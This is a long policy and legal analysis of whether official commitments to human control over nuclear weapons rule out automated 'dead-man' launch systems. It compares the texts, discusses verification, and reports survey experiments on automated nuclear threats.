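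The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argue that people are responsible for an action only if it comes from a process that responds to reasons and is their own. Someone on a powerful drug may not respond to reasons, and someone who acts because of brainwashing is following somebody else's reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this account to people acting through machines and arrive at two conditions, both necessary for meaningful human control.

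They call one of them *tracking*. The system must respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts on which those reasons depend. A system that gives the right answer still fails to do this if it would have given the same answer had the facts been different. They describe an image classifier that seemed able to tell wolves from huskies, but had learned to recognise the snow that appeared in most of the wolf photographs. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

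A trigger for nuclear weapons would have to satisfy two conditionals:

- If an enemy had destroyed the government, the system would fire.
- If no enemy had destroyed the government, the system would not fire, whatever else had happened.

Engineers could probably come close to meeting the requirement to fire after a real attack. The requirement not to fire otherwise is much harder, because it covers so many situations. Several kinds of sensor together can rule out an earthquake, but not the accidental detonation of one of the country's own warheads, because that would be a real nuclear explosion. Even after a real attack, the sensors would not show which country was responsible.

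Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also require the system to be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive. The Soviet exercise of 1984 showed that an order could reach a missile, but nobody can rehearse how a trigger would behave in a nuclear war. Their suggestion of simplifying the machine's surroundings, as a city can do by giving self-driving cars a lane away from cyclists, would not help much because no government can keep confusing events out of a war.

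Their other condition is *tracing*. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold him or her responsible for its effects. In one of their examples, programmers know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commanders' responsibility, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody satisfies the condition, because no one person has both kinds of understanding. The same could happen with a dead-man system if engineers know how the sensors fail and a leader with little time signs the order to activate it.

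A leader could avoid this by getting a thorough briefing before arming the system. The leader would then be like the drunk driver philosophers often use to explain tracing. The driver is incapable at the time of the crash but is responsible for it because he chose to drink knowing that he would drive. The comparison fits a dead leader well, but it is a little awkward for the claim that the leader was in control, since the driver was responsible for the crash without really being in control of the car.

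Scholars disagree about whether human control requires a decision made close to the time of attack. Peter Asaro, a philosopher who campaigns against autonomous weapons, argues that a person must make a "near-time decision" to start each attack. Roorda, another scholar of such weapons, replies that commanders can keep enough control by following proper targeting procedures beforehand. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control does not require closeness in time or space, but doubt that existing procedures are good enough. They also oppose letting current machines start attacks unsupervised in unpredictable surroundings. A defender of dead-man designs could cite their principle, but would have great difficulty meeting their conditions.

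The theory might still count a mistaken launch as under human control. It holds that a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control, because the weapon does what the commander wants. By the same reasoning, a leader who knew that a trigger could fire on a false alarm, and accepted this for the sake of deterrence, would have had control over the mistaken launch. Most leaders surely want to retaliate only for a real attack, in which case the trigger would not track their reasons. But the theory does not clearly exclude a reckless leader, so it is too loose to define human control in a promise about nuclear weapons.

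### The loose and strict readings

The phrase "human control" can be read in two ways.

On the *loose reading*, a launch is under human control if a person authorized to order it chose the firing rule in advance and the weapons fire according to that rule.

On the *strict reading*, a launch is under human control only if a person aware of the circumstances acts at the time of launch, and the weapons would not fire without that act.

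"At the time of launch" should mean that the person acts after the events that would justify the launch, and so is responding to them instead of predicting them. It cannot mean the same second, because some minutes always pass between a president's order and the launch. "Aware of the circumstances" should mean at least that the person knows what the evidence of an attack is and is free to refuse. It cannot mean fully informed, since no president would be. The president meets this test in an ordinary American launch, and a commander using Eisenhower's advance authority would have met it too. The missile crews do not meet it, because they never see the warning.

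Under the strict reading, the president who deliberately stayed quiet would not count as exercising human control. This is a weakness of the reading, because she plainly made a decision. The justification is that the machine would have fired even if she had been asleep.

The best argument for the loose reading is that people often decide better in advance. A leader who sets a launch rule in peacetime can spend months on it, hear from engineers about false alarms and revise it every year. A president woken in the night has a few minutes and a summary of the evidence. If human control means that a launch reflects a person's considered judgment, the advance decision may meet that standard better. Clifford put his changes to the Furtherance orders in writing almost three weeks before Johnson approved them, and officials consulted the Joint Chiefs and the commanders before Johnson decided. There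 would be no time for such a review during an attack. The loose reading would still exclude software that had learned for itself what counts as an attack, as the classifier learned to look for snow, because no person would have chosen the rule.

The best argument for the strict reading is that whoever sets a rule in advance has to guess the facts, and only someone present at the time can notice that the guess was wrong. Ceballos did not expect an unarmed boy, and Johnson's orders did not allow for an attack in which China had no part. Careful preparation reduces such errors, but a government that requires a person to confirm the launch can prepare just as carefully.

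The strict reading also fits the purpose of the promises better. Somebody builds every automatic launch system, sets its conditions and switches it on, so the loose reading would put nearly all such systems under human control, including the Soviet trigger that prompted calls for these promises. If a person hesitates over a real attack, submarines can still retaliate hours or days later, but nobody can call back missiles that a machine has fired by mistake.

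## Which dead-man designs does each text rule out?

Most of the official texts rule out a machine that fires nuclear weapons because leaders have fallen silent, but only on the strict reading; on the loose reading, most allow it. The clearest exception is the 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review, which probably forbids such a machine on either reading because it requires a human in the loop when the armed forces carry out a decision as well as when they prepare it.

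Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters in Lima that human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons was a "straightforward proposition", according to the White House. The Arms Control Association describes the Senate committee's proposed ban as categorical. Neither comment covers an order given in advance or a launch after contact is lost, so the verdicts in the table are interpretations of the wording, not official positions.

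Each row applies the text as if it bound the country that built the system. The Senate row uses the armed services committee's version, because Congress had not enacted a final defence law by early December 2026. The last row covers the expired 2023 bill, whose definition of human control gives different results. Where a cell has two entries, the loose reading comes before the strict one.

| Text | Automatic launch on silence | Armed in advance | Veto window | Delegation on silence | Sealed orders |
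|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 posture review | Probably forbidden / Forbidden | Probably forbidden / Forbidden | Probably forbidden / Forbidden | Allowed if people control the handover | Allowed |
| Three-power paper | Unclear / Forbidden | Unclear / Forbidden | Probably allowed / Forbidden | Allowed if people control the handover | Allowed |
| Lima statement | Allowed / Forbidden | Allowed / Forbidden | Allowed / Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
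| Section 1638 (AI only) | Allowed / Discouraged | Allowed / Discouraged | Allowed / Discouraged | Discouraged if AI issues the launch codes | Allowed |
| Senate committee's ban | Allowed / Forbidden | Allowed / Forbidden | Allowed / Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| 2023 bill (expired) | Forbidden if the machine selects targets | Forbidden if the machine selects targets | Unclear | Allowed | Allowed |

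"Discouraged" reflects the words "should not" in section 1638. The delegation column covers crews who know what the sensors have reported and may refuse to fire. A crew that followed a checklist without seeing any evidence would not meet the strict reading of human control.

### Does "executing" cover a machine's last act?

The U.S. Department of Defense promised a human in the loop for "all actions critical to" executing the president's decisions. This rules out a system armed in advance that sends the launch codes to the missiles by itself, because sending the codes is surely a critical action and no human is in the loop when it happens. A defender of the system would argue that the president decided to launch when arming it and that the machine only carried out the decision, but the promise applies to carrying out the decision, whenever it was made.

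The defender could answer that the president, by choosing the rule, was the human in the loop for everything the machine did later. That would make the word "executing" meaningless, since somebody chose the rule behind every automatic launch. It would also have let the department replace its missile crews with a cable while promising to "maintain" the human role. But the department never defined its terms, so the argument can't be ruled out entirely, and the table lists "probably forbidden" for the loose reading.

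The promise might also fail to cover automatic launch on silence. It applies to "decisions by the President", and a system left running by an earlier administration might fire without any decision by the president in office. But only the president can order a launch, so a government making this argument would have to admit that nobody had lawfully ordered the launch. If it instead called the standing rule a presidential decision, the promise would apply and require a human in the loop to carry it out.

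Section 1638 is easier to get around. In it, the U.S. Congress protected "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in the execution of the president's decisions, but did not require a human action at every critical point. When a president orders a dead-man system armed, officers turn keys or enter codes to switch it on. On the loose reading, those positive human actions might satisfy the section, because they execute a presidential decision.

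When Congress passed the section, American missiles stayed in their silos unless crews acted, and Congress presumably had that principle in mind. AI that launched missiles from unstaffed control centres would probably compromise the principle, no matter how many officers had helped switch it on. But the section only discourages such a system.

France, the United Kingdom and the United States also cover "executing" in their joint paper, but they promise "human control and involvement" instead of a human in the loop. A person can control an event in advance by setting the conditions for it. It is less obvious that a person can be involved in an action that happens days later, possibly after their death, but a court would treat someone who plants a time bomb on Monday as involved in Thursday's explosion. The joint wording therefore leaves more room for the loose reading than the American wording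 does.

The paper cannot require the leader who decides on a launch to be alive when it happens. When Britain submitted the paper, its submarines carried letters of last resort, in which a prime minister can order retaliation in advance, sometimes by years. The three governments described their promise as consistent with long-standing policy, so the paper must allow such advance decisions, at least when people carry them out.

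### Texts that cover only the decision

The Lima statement is the easiest text to reconcile with a system armed in advance. Biden and Xi affirmed human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons", and a leader who arms the system after a long briefing has controlled that decision about as fully as anyone could. They did not mention what happens afterwards, when a machine checks the sensors and fires. They also did not limit how long before a launch the decision can be made, so their wording does not distinguish a system armed days ago from one left running for ten years.

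Several reasons support a stricter reading of the statement. Control over something normally includes the power to change it, which a leader loses when the links fail. The two governments also spoke of maintaining control, which suggests control that lasts. Sullivan evidently saw the statement as a safeguard against handing nuclear weapons over to AI, and arming an AI dead-man system would hand them over for as long as the system was on. The Chinese version can also mean, at a stretch, that humans control the use of the weapons itself, which would be harder to do in advance.

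These points make the strict reading reasonable, but the text doesn't require it. An American or Chinese president who armed such a system could claim to have complied with the Lima statement, and its wording would support that claim.

The Senate committee's ban, in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), has a similar weakness. It would forbid the defense secretary to use autonomy or AI "for the decision to initiate" a nuclear launch, but if the president made that decision when arming the system, the machine took no part in it. A companion section supports this argument, because it would require regulations to ensure that decisions on the use of force are "attributable to human commanders and operators". A launch can be attributable to a dead president, much as the courts held the owners of traps responsible for the injuries the traps caused.

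The strict reading is nevertheless stronger here than it is for Lima. The committee defined autonomy to include any capability that makes an action "automatic". An automatic device follows a rule that a person gave it. If a person's choice of the rule were enough to satisfy the ban, including automatic devices would have no effect, and the ban would cover only software that set its own rule for when to fire. Courts usually assume that lawmakers intended a definition to have an effect.

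The committee addressed the ban to the defense secretary, not the president. That probably matters little, since the Pentagon would build and run any dead-man system. The phrase "Except as may be provided in another statute" is a larger loophole, because it would let a later Congress authorise such a system without repealing the ban.

Of these texts, only the 2023 bill in the U.S. Congress would rule out the loose reading entirely. It would have required humans to control the time of use, and nobody controls when a dead-man system fires once it is armed. But the bill would have applied only to weapons that select their targets, which a dead-man system might not do.

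### Is a veto window "in the loop"?

With a veto window, the launch proceeds at a deadline unless the leaders veto it, so they are on the loop. The posture review requires a human in the loop and therefore rules this design out. The department probably did not mean "in the loop" in the everyday sense of being kept informed, which a veto window would satisfy, because the review would then promise only that somebody is told about the launch.

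The three-power wording is more lenient, because a supervisor who can halt a process has some control over it and is arguably involved. However, the three governments also promised procedures that give leaders "sufficient time" in a crisis. A five-minute window would be hard to reconcile with that promise. Several hours might be enough, but the design would then lose the speed that made it attractive, and the government could just as well wait for an order.

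A system that notifies leaders and launches unless they object conflicts with section 1638, because failing to object is not a positive action. It is unclear whether the 2023 bill rules out such a system, even if the machine selects the targets. Leaders who received the notice would know the launch time and could prevent the launch, but they would not have chosen it, and leaders who missed the notice would have no control.

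### Does a crew make delegation acceptable?

Under delegation on silence, people perform the last act, which meets the most obvious requirement of every text. But if a timer and sensors release the unlocking codes to the crew without anyone confirming that contact is lost, a machine has already performed an action the launch depends on. The posture review and the three-power paper cover all critical actions, so both seem to require a person at that step too. A government could easily meet this requirement by having a duty officer try the backup links and then release the codes.

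Section 1638 raises a different objection, because Congress listed "the validation of communications from command authorities", as well as positive human actions, among the safeguards that AI should not compromise. In an ordinary launch, the crew checks the codes to establish that the order came from the national leadership. After a decapitating attack, no such order arrives. If AI concluded that the leaders were dead and issued the codes itself, the crew's check would succeed, but it would confirm only that the AI had sent the message.

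The phrase "decisions by the President" also fits this design awkwardly, because the president decides to delegate and the crew later decide to fire. The American texts require a human role in carrying out the president's decision, but they do not specify who may receive the authority, what rank they must hold or how much they must know. A design that left the launch decision to a 25-year-old officer alone in a bunker, as in Thompson's account of Perimeter, could comply with every text in the table.

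Sealed orders raise fewer problems because a commander and crew carry them out, and the commander must first judge whether the government still exists. Even a letter that instructs the commander to fire would satisfy the strict reading, as long as he knows what evidence of an attack there is and can refuse.

### Timers and relays

A dead-man switch can be built without artificial intelligence, from a pressure gauge, a light sensor, a receiver and a timer. The trigger that Soviet engineers proposed in the 1980s was probably closer to this than to modern software. Section 1638 would not cover such a switch, because Congress referred only to "artificial intelligence efforts". A government could also use AI to detect nuclear explosions, as Congress encouraged in warning networks, and connect the output to a simple relay that fires the missiles. It could then argue that AI had only provided a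 warning.

Senator Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) has the same gap, because it applies only to AI as a 2020 law defines it. That definition is built around systems that form models of what they perceive, and a circuit that compares a pressure reading with a fixed number hardly fits it. The bill is broader than the committee's ban in one respect, since it covers AI used in the "execution of the launch" as well as in targeting. The defense secretary would have to designate such AI as high-consequence, and a senior official would have to approve it in writing before deployment. The Pentagon would normally notify Congress 15 days before deployment, but in extraordinary circumstances it could wait until 48 hours afterwards.

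The promises in the posture review and the three-power paper do not mention AI, so they apply equally to a dead-man system built on a relay and one built on a neural network. Read literally, the Lima statement also covers both kinds, although the two governments presented it as a statement about AI.

The committee's ban is harder to apply. A timer that sends a code when it reaches zero counts as autonomy under the committee's definition because it makes an action automatic. But a later subsection limits the "requirements" of the new rules to lethal autonomous weapon systems and to AI used in lethal targeting. The committee defined an autonomous weapon system as one that can "select and engage targets" without further intervention. A switch connected to missiles with a fixed target list doesn't select targets, so it may fall outside that definition.

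A Pentagon lawyer could use Gillibrand's definitions, which follow Directive 3000.09, to argue that a simple dead-man switch is only semi-autonomous. Under those definitions, a weapon is semi-autonomous if an operator has selected the targets and the machine handles functions such as "timing of when to fire". A simple dead-man switch automates only the timing. The 2023 sponsors also borrowed the directive's definitions, so the same argument could have kept a simple switch outside their bill. A system that chose among several target lists according to the kind of attack would be easier to classify as autonomous.

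The argument probably fails for the committee's ban. The same list of prohibitions bars the Pentagon from using AI to monitor or profile people in the United States in ways that the Constitution does not permit. If the prohibitions were limited to lethal weapons and tools for lethal targeting, the surveillance ban would forbid almost nothing, because surveillance software is usually neither. The committee also put its "requirement" and its "prohibitions" in separate subsections, which suggests that it did not mean a limit on one to apply to the other. On balance, the nuclear ban covers timers and relays.

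Under the committee's emergency exemption, nothing in the new rules is to prevent the "rapid development and deployment" of military systems that rely on AI in a national security crisis, conflict or war. Those are the times when a leader would want to arm a dead-man system. The exemption mentions deployment, while the ban is on use, so the Pentagon could perhaps install the system but not let it decide on a launch. That distinction offers little protection when the installed system needs no further human action. The rapid deployment clause also covers only systems that rely on AI, so it oddly favors AI over relays. The committee described all these rules as temporary, until the technologies "mature", with no exception for the nuclear ban.

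### One launch, step by step

A single invented case makes the differences easier to see. It assumes that every text binds the government concerned, and its dead-man system has sensors, a timer and relays, but no AI.

1. **Monday, 18:00.** After a two-hour briefing in a severe crisis, the president orders the system armed, and two officers turn keys to switch it on. It will launch 50 missiles at fixed targets if two kinds of sensor report a nuclear explosion in the capital and no signal arrives from the president or a listed successor for 15 minutes. It will launch another 50 an hour later unless someone cancels.
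2. **Thursday, 02:10.** Light and seismic sensors report explosions in the capital.
3. **02:12.** The links to the president go dead, and the timer starts.
4. **02:12 to 02:27.** A successor, alive aboard an aircraft, tries repeatedly to get through.
5. **02:27.** The timer reaches zero. A relay sends the codes, and 50 missiles leave their silos.
6. **02:40.** The successor reaches the command centre and orders everything to stop.

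Section 1638 does not apply to any of these steps, because the system contains no AI. Using AI to judge the sensor data at 02:10 would raise little objection under the section, since Congress welcomed AI in early warning. Using AI to send the codes at 02:27 would compromise the principle of positive human actions under the strict reading.

None of the texts clearly forbids the arming on Monday. On the loose reading, the president has now decided to launch, so the posture review's promise about "informing" applies to the Monday briefing, and people must take part in telling the president how often the sensors fail. On the strict reading, nobody has yet decided to use nuclear weapons. The 2023 bill could apply this early if switching the system on counts as using it and the system counts as autonomous.

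Arming the system also bears on a promise about targeting. In their joint paper, the three governments stated that they do not target their nuclear weapons "at any other State's territory", and the Pentagon said it aims its missiles at the open ocean "day-to-day". Somebody has to load real targets when the system is turned on. The Pentagon's wording allows for that in a crisis, but the joint paper mentions no exception. A permanently active system would have to load the targets itself when it fired, or its missiles would land in the sea. Loading them would be one more critical action taken without a person.

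At 02:10, machines conclude that an attack has taken place. The posture review requires a human in the loop for this step whether the president has yet to decide or decided on Monday. In the first case the sensors inform the decision, and in the second they help execute it by checking the condition it depends on. The three-power paper covers the same step but calls for control and involvement, which a defender could claim the Monday briefing had provided. The Lima statement and the Senate ban cover only the decision, so they don't prevent a machine from reading a sensor. The 2023 bill doesn't prevent this either.

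None of the texts addresses a loss of contact like the one at 02:12. The posture review applies "in all cases", so it makes no exception for a president who can't be reached. On the strict reading of the Lima statement, human control ends at 02:12 because nobody can change the outcome after that, while on the loose reading it is the same as it was on Monday. The Senate ban also has a strict reading, in which the timer makes the decision, and a loose one, in which it carries out the president's.

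While the timer runs, the authority to decide may belong to the successor, who has not decided to launch. The American review refers to decisions by the president, and if the president has died, that means the successor in the aircraft. A president's orders normally remain in force until a successor cancels them, but this successor is trying to cancel one and cannot. The joint paper's phrase "sovereign decisions" is more favourable to the Monday order, because it ties the decision to the state rather than to one official.

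On the strict reading, the launch at 02:27 violates the posture review, the three-power paper, the Lima statement and the Senate ban. On the loose reading, it probably still violates the posture review, but the Lima statement and the Senate ban allow it, and it is unclear whether the three-power paper does. The 2023 bill probably would not apply, because planners had fixed the targets in advance. If it did apply, it would forbid the launch, because no person controlled the timing.

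### What does "terminate" require?

The successor's order to stop comes 13 minutes after the first missiles have launched, and nobody can recall them. The second 50 are not due to launch until 03:27. The posture review covers decisions to "initiate and terminate" nuclear use, so it requires a human in the loop for carrying out the order to stop. In practice, officers at the command centre must be able to disconnect the system. A design that accepted no new orders after its timer ran out would break the commitment, even if the president had wanted it to work that way.

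Suppose instead that the successor had also died. There would be no decision to terminate for anyone to carry out, because no one who could make it would be left, so the promise, read literally, would require nothing on Thursday morning. It would still affect what engineers built beforehand. The department promised to keep a human in the loop in all cases, and no human is in the loop when a machine keeps firing after everyone who could stop it has died. The most sensible way to keep the promise is to make each further salvo wait for a person.

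Most of the other texts do not address whether people must be able to stop the system. The committee that wrote the U.S. Senate bill would require autonomous weapons in general to have mechanisms for people to intervene in or terminate the use of force "at all stages during mission execution", but only "when appropriate given system design". The designers of a dead-man system could argue that an off switch is inappropriate, because an enemy who found it could prevent retaliation.

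### A clause that would close the gaps

A clause that excluded every automatic launch after silence might read as follows:

> (1) No official may develop, install, arm or use a system that can launch a nuclear weapon without the human acts this clause requires. (2) A person with legal authority to order the launch must give the order after the events that justify it, knowing the evidence for those events and free to refuse. (3) People must then carry out the order by positive acts, and the weapon must be unable to launch without those acts. (4) Silence, loss of contact or failure to object never counts as an order or a positive act. Launch authority may pass to someone else after a loss of contact only if a person first confirms the loss and then makes the transfer. (5) People must be able to cancel a launch until the weapon has left, and each further salvo must have its own positive acts.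 (6) This clause applies in peace and in war, and to every device, whether or not it uses artificial intelligence.

The first paragraph covers development and installation, so it would take effect years before a crisis. The second writes the strict reading into the rule, and the fourth removes the ambiguity about veto windows. The Senate committee's rules for autonomous weapons already contain a similar default. Under them, a weapon that is not designed to finish an attack within the time its commander intended must stop or ask for more input. A dead-man system instead treats missing input as permission.

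The clause would forbid some things that governments may want to keep. A leader who expected a decapitating attack could no longer arm a machine to retaliate. North Korea could not use a machine to carry out the "automatic" strikes in its law, and officers acting under the law would have to be free to refuse. Russia could keep Perimeter only if its operators saw the evidence and could decide against firing. Any state with nuclear-armed missile interceptors, as Russia has had around Moscow, would need a person to authorise each use, even though there might be only minutes to intercept a missile.

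Britain would have to change the meaning of some of its letters, though perhaps not the practice of writing them. A prime minister could authorise a submarine commander to retaliate but could not order it, because the person who gives the launch order must be free to refuse. The difference may be small once the government is gone, since nobody could enforce the prime minister's order anyway. But a prime minister who wanted retaliation to be certain would object to stating in writing that the commander may refuse.

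The clause would not forbid launch under attack, because the president would act after the warning arrived. A president who had three minutes to decide and relied on a mistaken assessment could still start a nuclear war without violating the text.

The greatest drawback of banning automatic launch is that it would push frightened leaders towards predelegation. A president who could not arm a machine might give launch authority to five commanders, each of whom could mistake a communications failure for the end of the government. The United States gave up such arrangements because it came to think the risks outweighed the benefits. A commander who hears nothing can at least try another radio before deciding, but any one of the five could launch without doing so.

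## Can the promises be checked, and would states keep them?

A government could sign a clause like the one above and immediately break it, and other governments would probably not notice. Arms control has usually dealt with objects that inspectors or satellites can count. Under New START, the US-Russian treaty that expired in February 2026, each country could visit the other's missile bases and count the warheads on a chosen missile. But a dead-man system might consist of some software and a link between two machines that the armed forces already own, with no new object to count.

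### Why a breach would be hard to see

Governments have good reason to keep their command systems secret, since an enemy who knows how a launch order travels has a better chance of blocking or forging it. Schwartz and Horowitz doubt that any state would share the source code of an automated launch system, because an enemy might find a weakness in it. A state without such a system would have the same difficulty proving that it had none, because it would have to reveal its ordinary launch software to show that nothing was hidden there. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* warns that countries may have no way to verify human control of each other's weapons.

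Even a visitor inside a command post would learn little. A Phalanx gun looks the same whether the operator or the machine decides when it fires, and so would a missile silo. Inspectors might confirm that a missile can't launch until two officers turn their keys, but technicians could load software the same day that accepts a timer's signal instead, then remove it before the next visit. A system armed in advance would be even harder to detect, because leaders would leave it off in peacetime and might never turn it on.

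A ban on dead-man systems would be harder to verify than a ban on underground nuclear tests, because an underground explosion shakes the ground in other countries, while an idle dead-man system gives off no signal. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) begins in early 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests and disagreed about how to verify it. The United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. They never agreed, and the treaty they signed that August left out underground tests, which instruments could confuse with earthquakes.

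Inspectors would also need to know what counts as human control. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026) draws lessons from nuclear verification for limits on AI, and calls definitions and mechanics "really annoying (and critical)". On the loose reading of human control, an inspector would ask for proof that a leader had approved the firing rule, while on the strict reading the inspector would have to establish that no machine could fire unless a person acted at the time.

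### What evidence could a government offer?

Evidence that a state is keeping its promise is useful only if a cheating state would find it hard to produce. Suppose an analyst sees a 10 per cent chance that a country has a secret dead-man system, and the country then publishes a doctrine of human control. If nine in ten honest governments would publish such a doctrine and eight in ten cheating ones would too, the analyst should lower the estimate only to about 9 per cent. Other evidence, which nine in ten honest governments but only two in ten cheating ones could produce, would lower it to about 2 per cent.

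A government that intends to cheat can easily publish doctrine. In its national report to the 2026 NPT review conference, quoted by the Arms Control Association, Russia stated that "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role" in its nuclear affairs and called this approach an "immutable constant". This went further than its position at the United Nations the previous October, when it objected that nobody had defined human control. But a "decisive role" for people is compatible with Perimeter, and arguably with a machine that launches by itself once a leader has armed it. Doctrine is more useful when it is more specific. If a government wrote that no sensor reading or loss of contact could release a launch code unless a person acted, a single leaked document could prove it had lied.

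An exercise can show that a launch system works with people in it, but not that it could not work without them. Foreign observers may not recognise what they are watching, as happened at first with the 1984 test of Perimeter. Even the country running an exercise learns less than it would like. Jack Shanahan, the former head of the Pentagon's AI centre, writes in the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that exercises and wargames are "crucial, yet insufficient", and that no current simulation can capture the whole command system in a real crisis.

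Exchanges between experts could help with the definitions. Panda proposes a verification exchange for AI and recommends doing the technical work now, even if a political opening seems unlikely. Seismologists did this for the test ban, starting work as an international group in Geneva in 1976, twenty years before governments concluded a treaty banning all tests. Experts on nuclear command could try to design a human step that a country can demonstrate without revealing its code, such as a physical switch that breaks the circuit to the missiles. However, they could not certify that a country was keeping its promise, and a government's participation would not show that it intended to.

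A state's own reviewers have the best access, because they can read the software and interview the crews. Foreign governments would still have to trust the reviewers' findings. Those findings would be more credible if the reviewers reported to a legislature that included the government's opponents, as they would in the United States but not in China or North Korea.

Spies and defectors may be the most important source of evidence. They can expose a breach, but they can't prove there isn't one. Their information can also come late. The Soviet Perimeter system was on duty by 1985, and Blair described it publicly in 1993, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

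### Who would reveal a dead-man system?

A dead-man system deters only an enemy who knows about it, so a government that wants deterrence has to reveal that it has broken its promise, and no inspectors are needed to find out. A government that only wants to be sure of retaliation can keep the system secret, as the Soviet government did. A secret system is more dangerous in one respect, because other countries would not know that an accidental explosion and a broken cable could together start a launch.

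Schwartz and Horowitz point out that if automation makes threats more effective, a state may falsely claim to have automated its weapons rather than take the risk of doing so. It would then still be keeping its promise of human control, despite saying otherwise. They think a claim would be easier to believe from a country that was losing a war, or from an autocrat known to distrust the armed forces. A leader could also demonstrate the system, announce it publicly or tell the target in private. Some governments may prefer to leave their enemies uncertain, as North Korea's law on "automatic" strikes already does.

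The temptation to automate also differs between countries. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a discussion of automation in nuclear command, includes the argument that the United States doesn't need an automated chain of command but Russia does. Russia relies less on submarines than the United States, and its planners have long feared a strike on Moscow. Schwartz and Horowitz therefore recommend forces that can survive a first strike as the best way to reduce the temptation to automate for defensive reasons.

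### The Estonia experiment

Whether a government would gain anything by announcing an automated system is partly an empirical question. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, investigated it with three survey experiments in Britain, focusing more on aggression than on retaliation. A threat to use nuclear weapons against another nuclear power is hard to believe, because carrying it out would invite destruction. The economist Thomas Schelling compared such confrontations to a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. Schwartz and Horowitz reasoned that an automated launch system might have the same effect, since a computer does not fear retaliation.

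Respondents read about a crisis set in 2030. The war in Ukraine has ended, Vladimir Putin still leads Russia, and Russian forces have invaded Estonia, a NATO member that Britain is bound to help defend. Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia.

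The scenario then had two versions. In one, Putin would make the final decision. In the other, a computer would have the final say, and Russia's AI would launch automatically if its early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. In both, British and American intelligence confirmed that Putin had given the order, and the automated version also stated that the system was on.

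The researchers measured the threat's credibility by asking for the percentage chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed Putin's line. They measured its effectiveness by asking whether Britain should join NATO in crossing the line, on a seven-point scale from strong support to strong opposition. Each member of the public saw one version. In the second survey, the researchers made the contrast between the versions less stark by removing the sentences about whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision. They kept that wording for the members of parliament (MPs), who each saw both versions in random order because there were so few of them.

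| | First public survey | Second public survey | MPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | September 2023 | February 2024 | October 2024 |
| Respondents | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Effect of automation on the perceived chance of Russian nuclear use | Up 12.3 percentage points | Up | No significant change, about 39% in both versions |
| Effect on willingness to cross Putin's line | Lower; strong opposition was 20% instead of 10.9% | No significant change | Down about 9 percentage points |
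| Effect on the perceived risk of a mistaken launch | Up more than 13 percentage points | Up | No significant change |

In their 2026 summary for *War on the Rocks*, Schwartz and Horowitz wrote that automation raised the public's belief in the threat by more than 13 points, slightly above the journal article's figure for the first survey. Automation made the threat more believable to the public in both surveys.

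The MPs' answers are harder to explain. They did not think Russia was more likely to fire if its launch decisions were automated, yet they were less willing to confront it. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates, because nobody can bargain with a computer, and so preferred the safer course. The MPs may also have thought that voters would more easily forgive them for backing down from a machine. Both explanations are plausible, but a change of nine percentage points among 117 MPs is about ten people, so the result needs to be repeated before anyone relies on it much.

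Automation was also far from decisive. In the first public survey, between 42 and 47 per cent of respondents still supported crossing Putin's line, depending on the version they read. Schwartz and Horowitz had expected an automated threat to work against Russia by alarming people and increasing support for military spending and for keeping Britain's nuclear weapons. They found no significant effect on any of these, perhaps because the invasion and the nuclear threat had already alarmed people in both versions. They did not ask the MPs these questions.

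The experiment's main limitation is that, in its scenario, intelligence agencies told respondents that the system was real and switched on. A real government would probably have to guess, and might suspect a bluff. The results therefore show what an automated threat could achieve once the aggressor had proved that the system was real and active. Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that uncertainty could weaken the effect and call for more research on this, but they argue that even a moderate chance that the system exists might frighten an opponent.

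Putin's system is also not a dead-man system, because it would fire while he was alive and in contact. The case for a dead-man system is that it would deter an attack on a country's leaders. Automation may add less deterrence there, because most people already expect a country to retaliate if a nuclear attack destroys its capital. Respondents risked nothing by their answers, and the average MP is not an expert on nuclear weapons. The surveys also covered only one country and one adversary.

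Still, the experiment is reasonable evidence that a leader could expect some benefit from automating a nuclear threat or appearing to. Schwartz and Horowitz conclude from the MPs' disbelief that the incentive to do so is "somewhat limited", and they strongly advise states against building such systems.

### Reasons to keep the promise

The danger of false alarms gives governments a selfish reason to keep people in control. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported an American missile launch. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a computer error and did not report it to his superiors as an attack. A machine that acts on warning data, like the one in the Estonia scenario, could have fired. A dead-man trigger that waited for nuclear explosions would have ignored Petrov's alarm, but it could fail in other ways. A state that launched by mistake would probably suffer nuclear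 retaliation, so it has reason to avoid the risk whether or not anyone is checking.

Leaders also like to keep control of their own forces. Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, divides nuclear safeguards into three types and considers which ones leaders have reason to accept. One type makes sure that weapons respond only to genuine orders, and another limits the damage that one compromised part of the system can do. Leaders tend to welcome both because they protect the leader's own control. They often resist the third type, which checks the leader's orders, such as by requiring a second person to agree.

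By this reasoning, governments are more likely to keep promises about who decides to launch than promises about who carries out the order. Few leaders would want a dead-man system that could fire while they were trying to stop it. But missile crews can refuse an order, which a leader may regard as a defect. An autocrat who feared a coup might trust a machine more than the officers who would otherwise receive launch authority if contact were lost.

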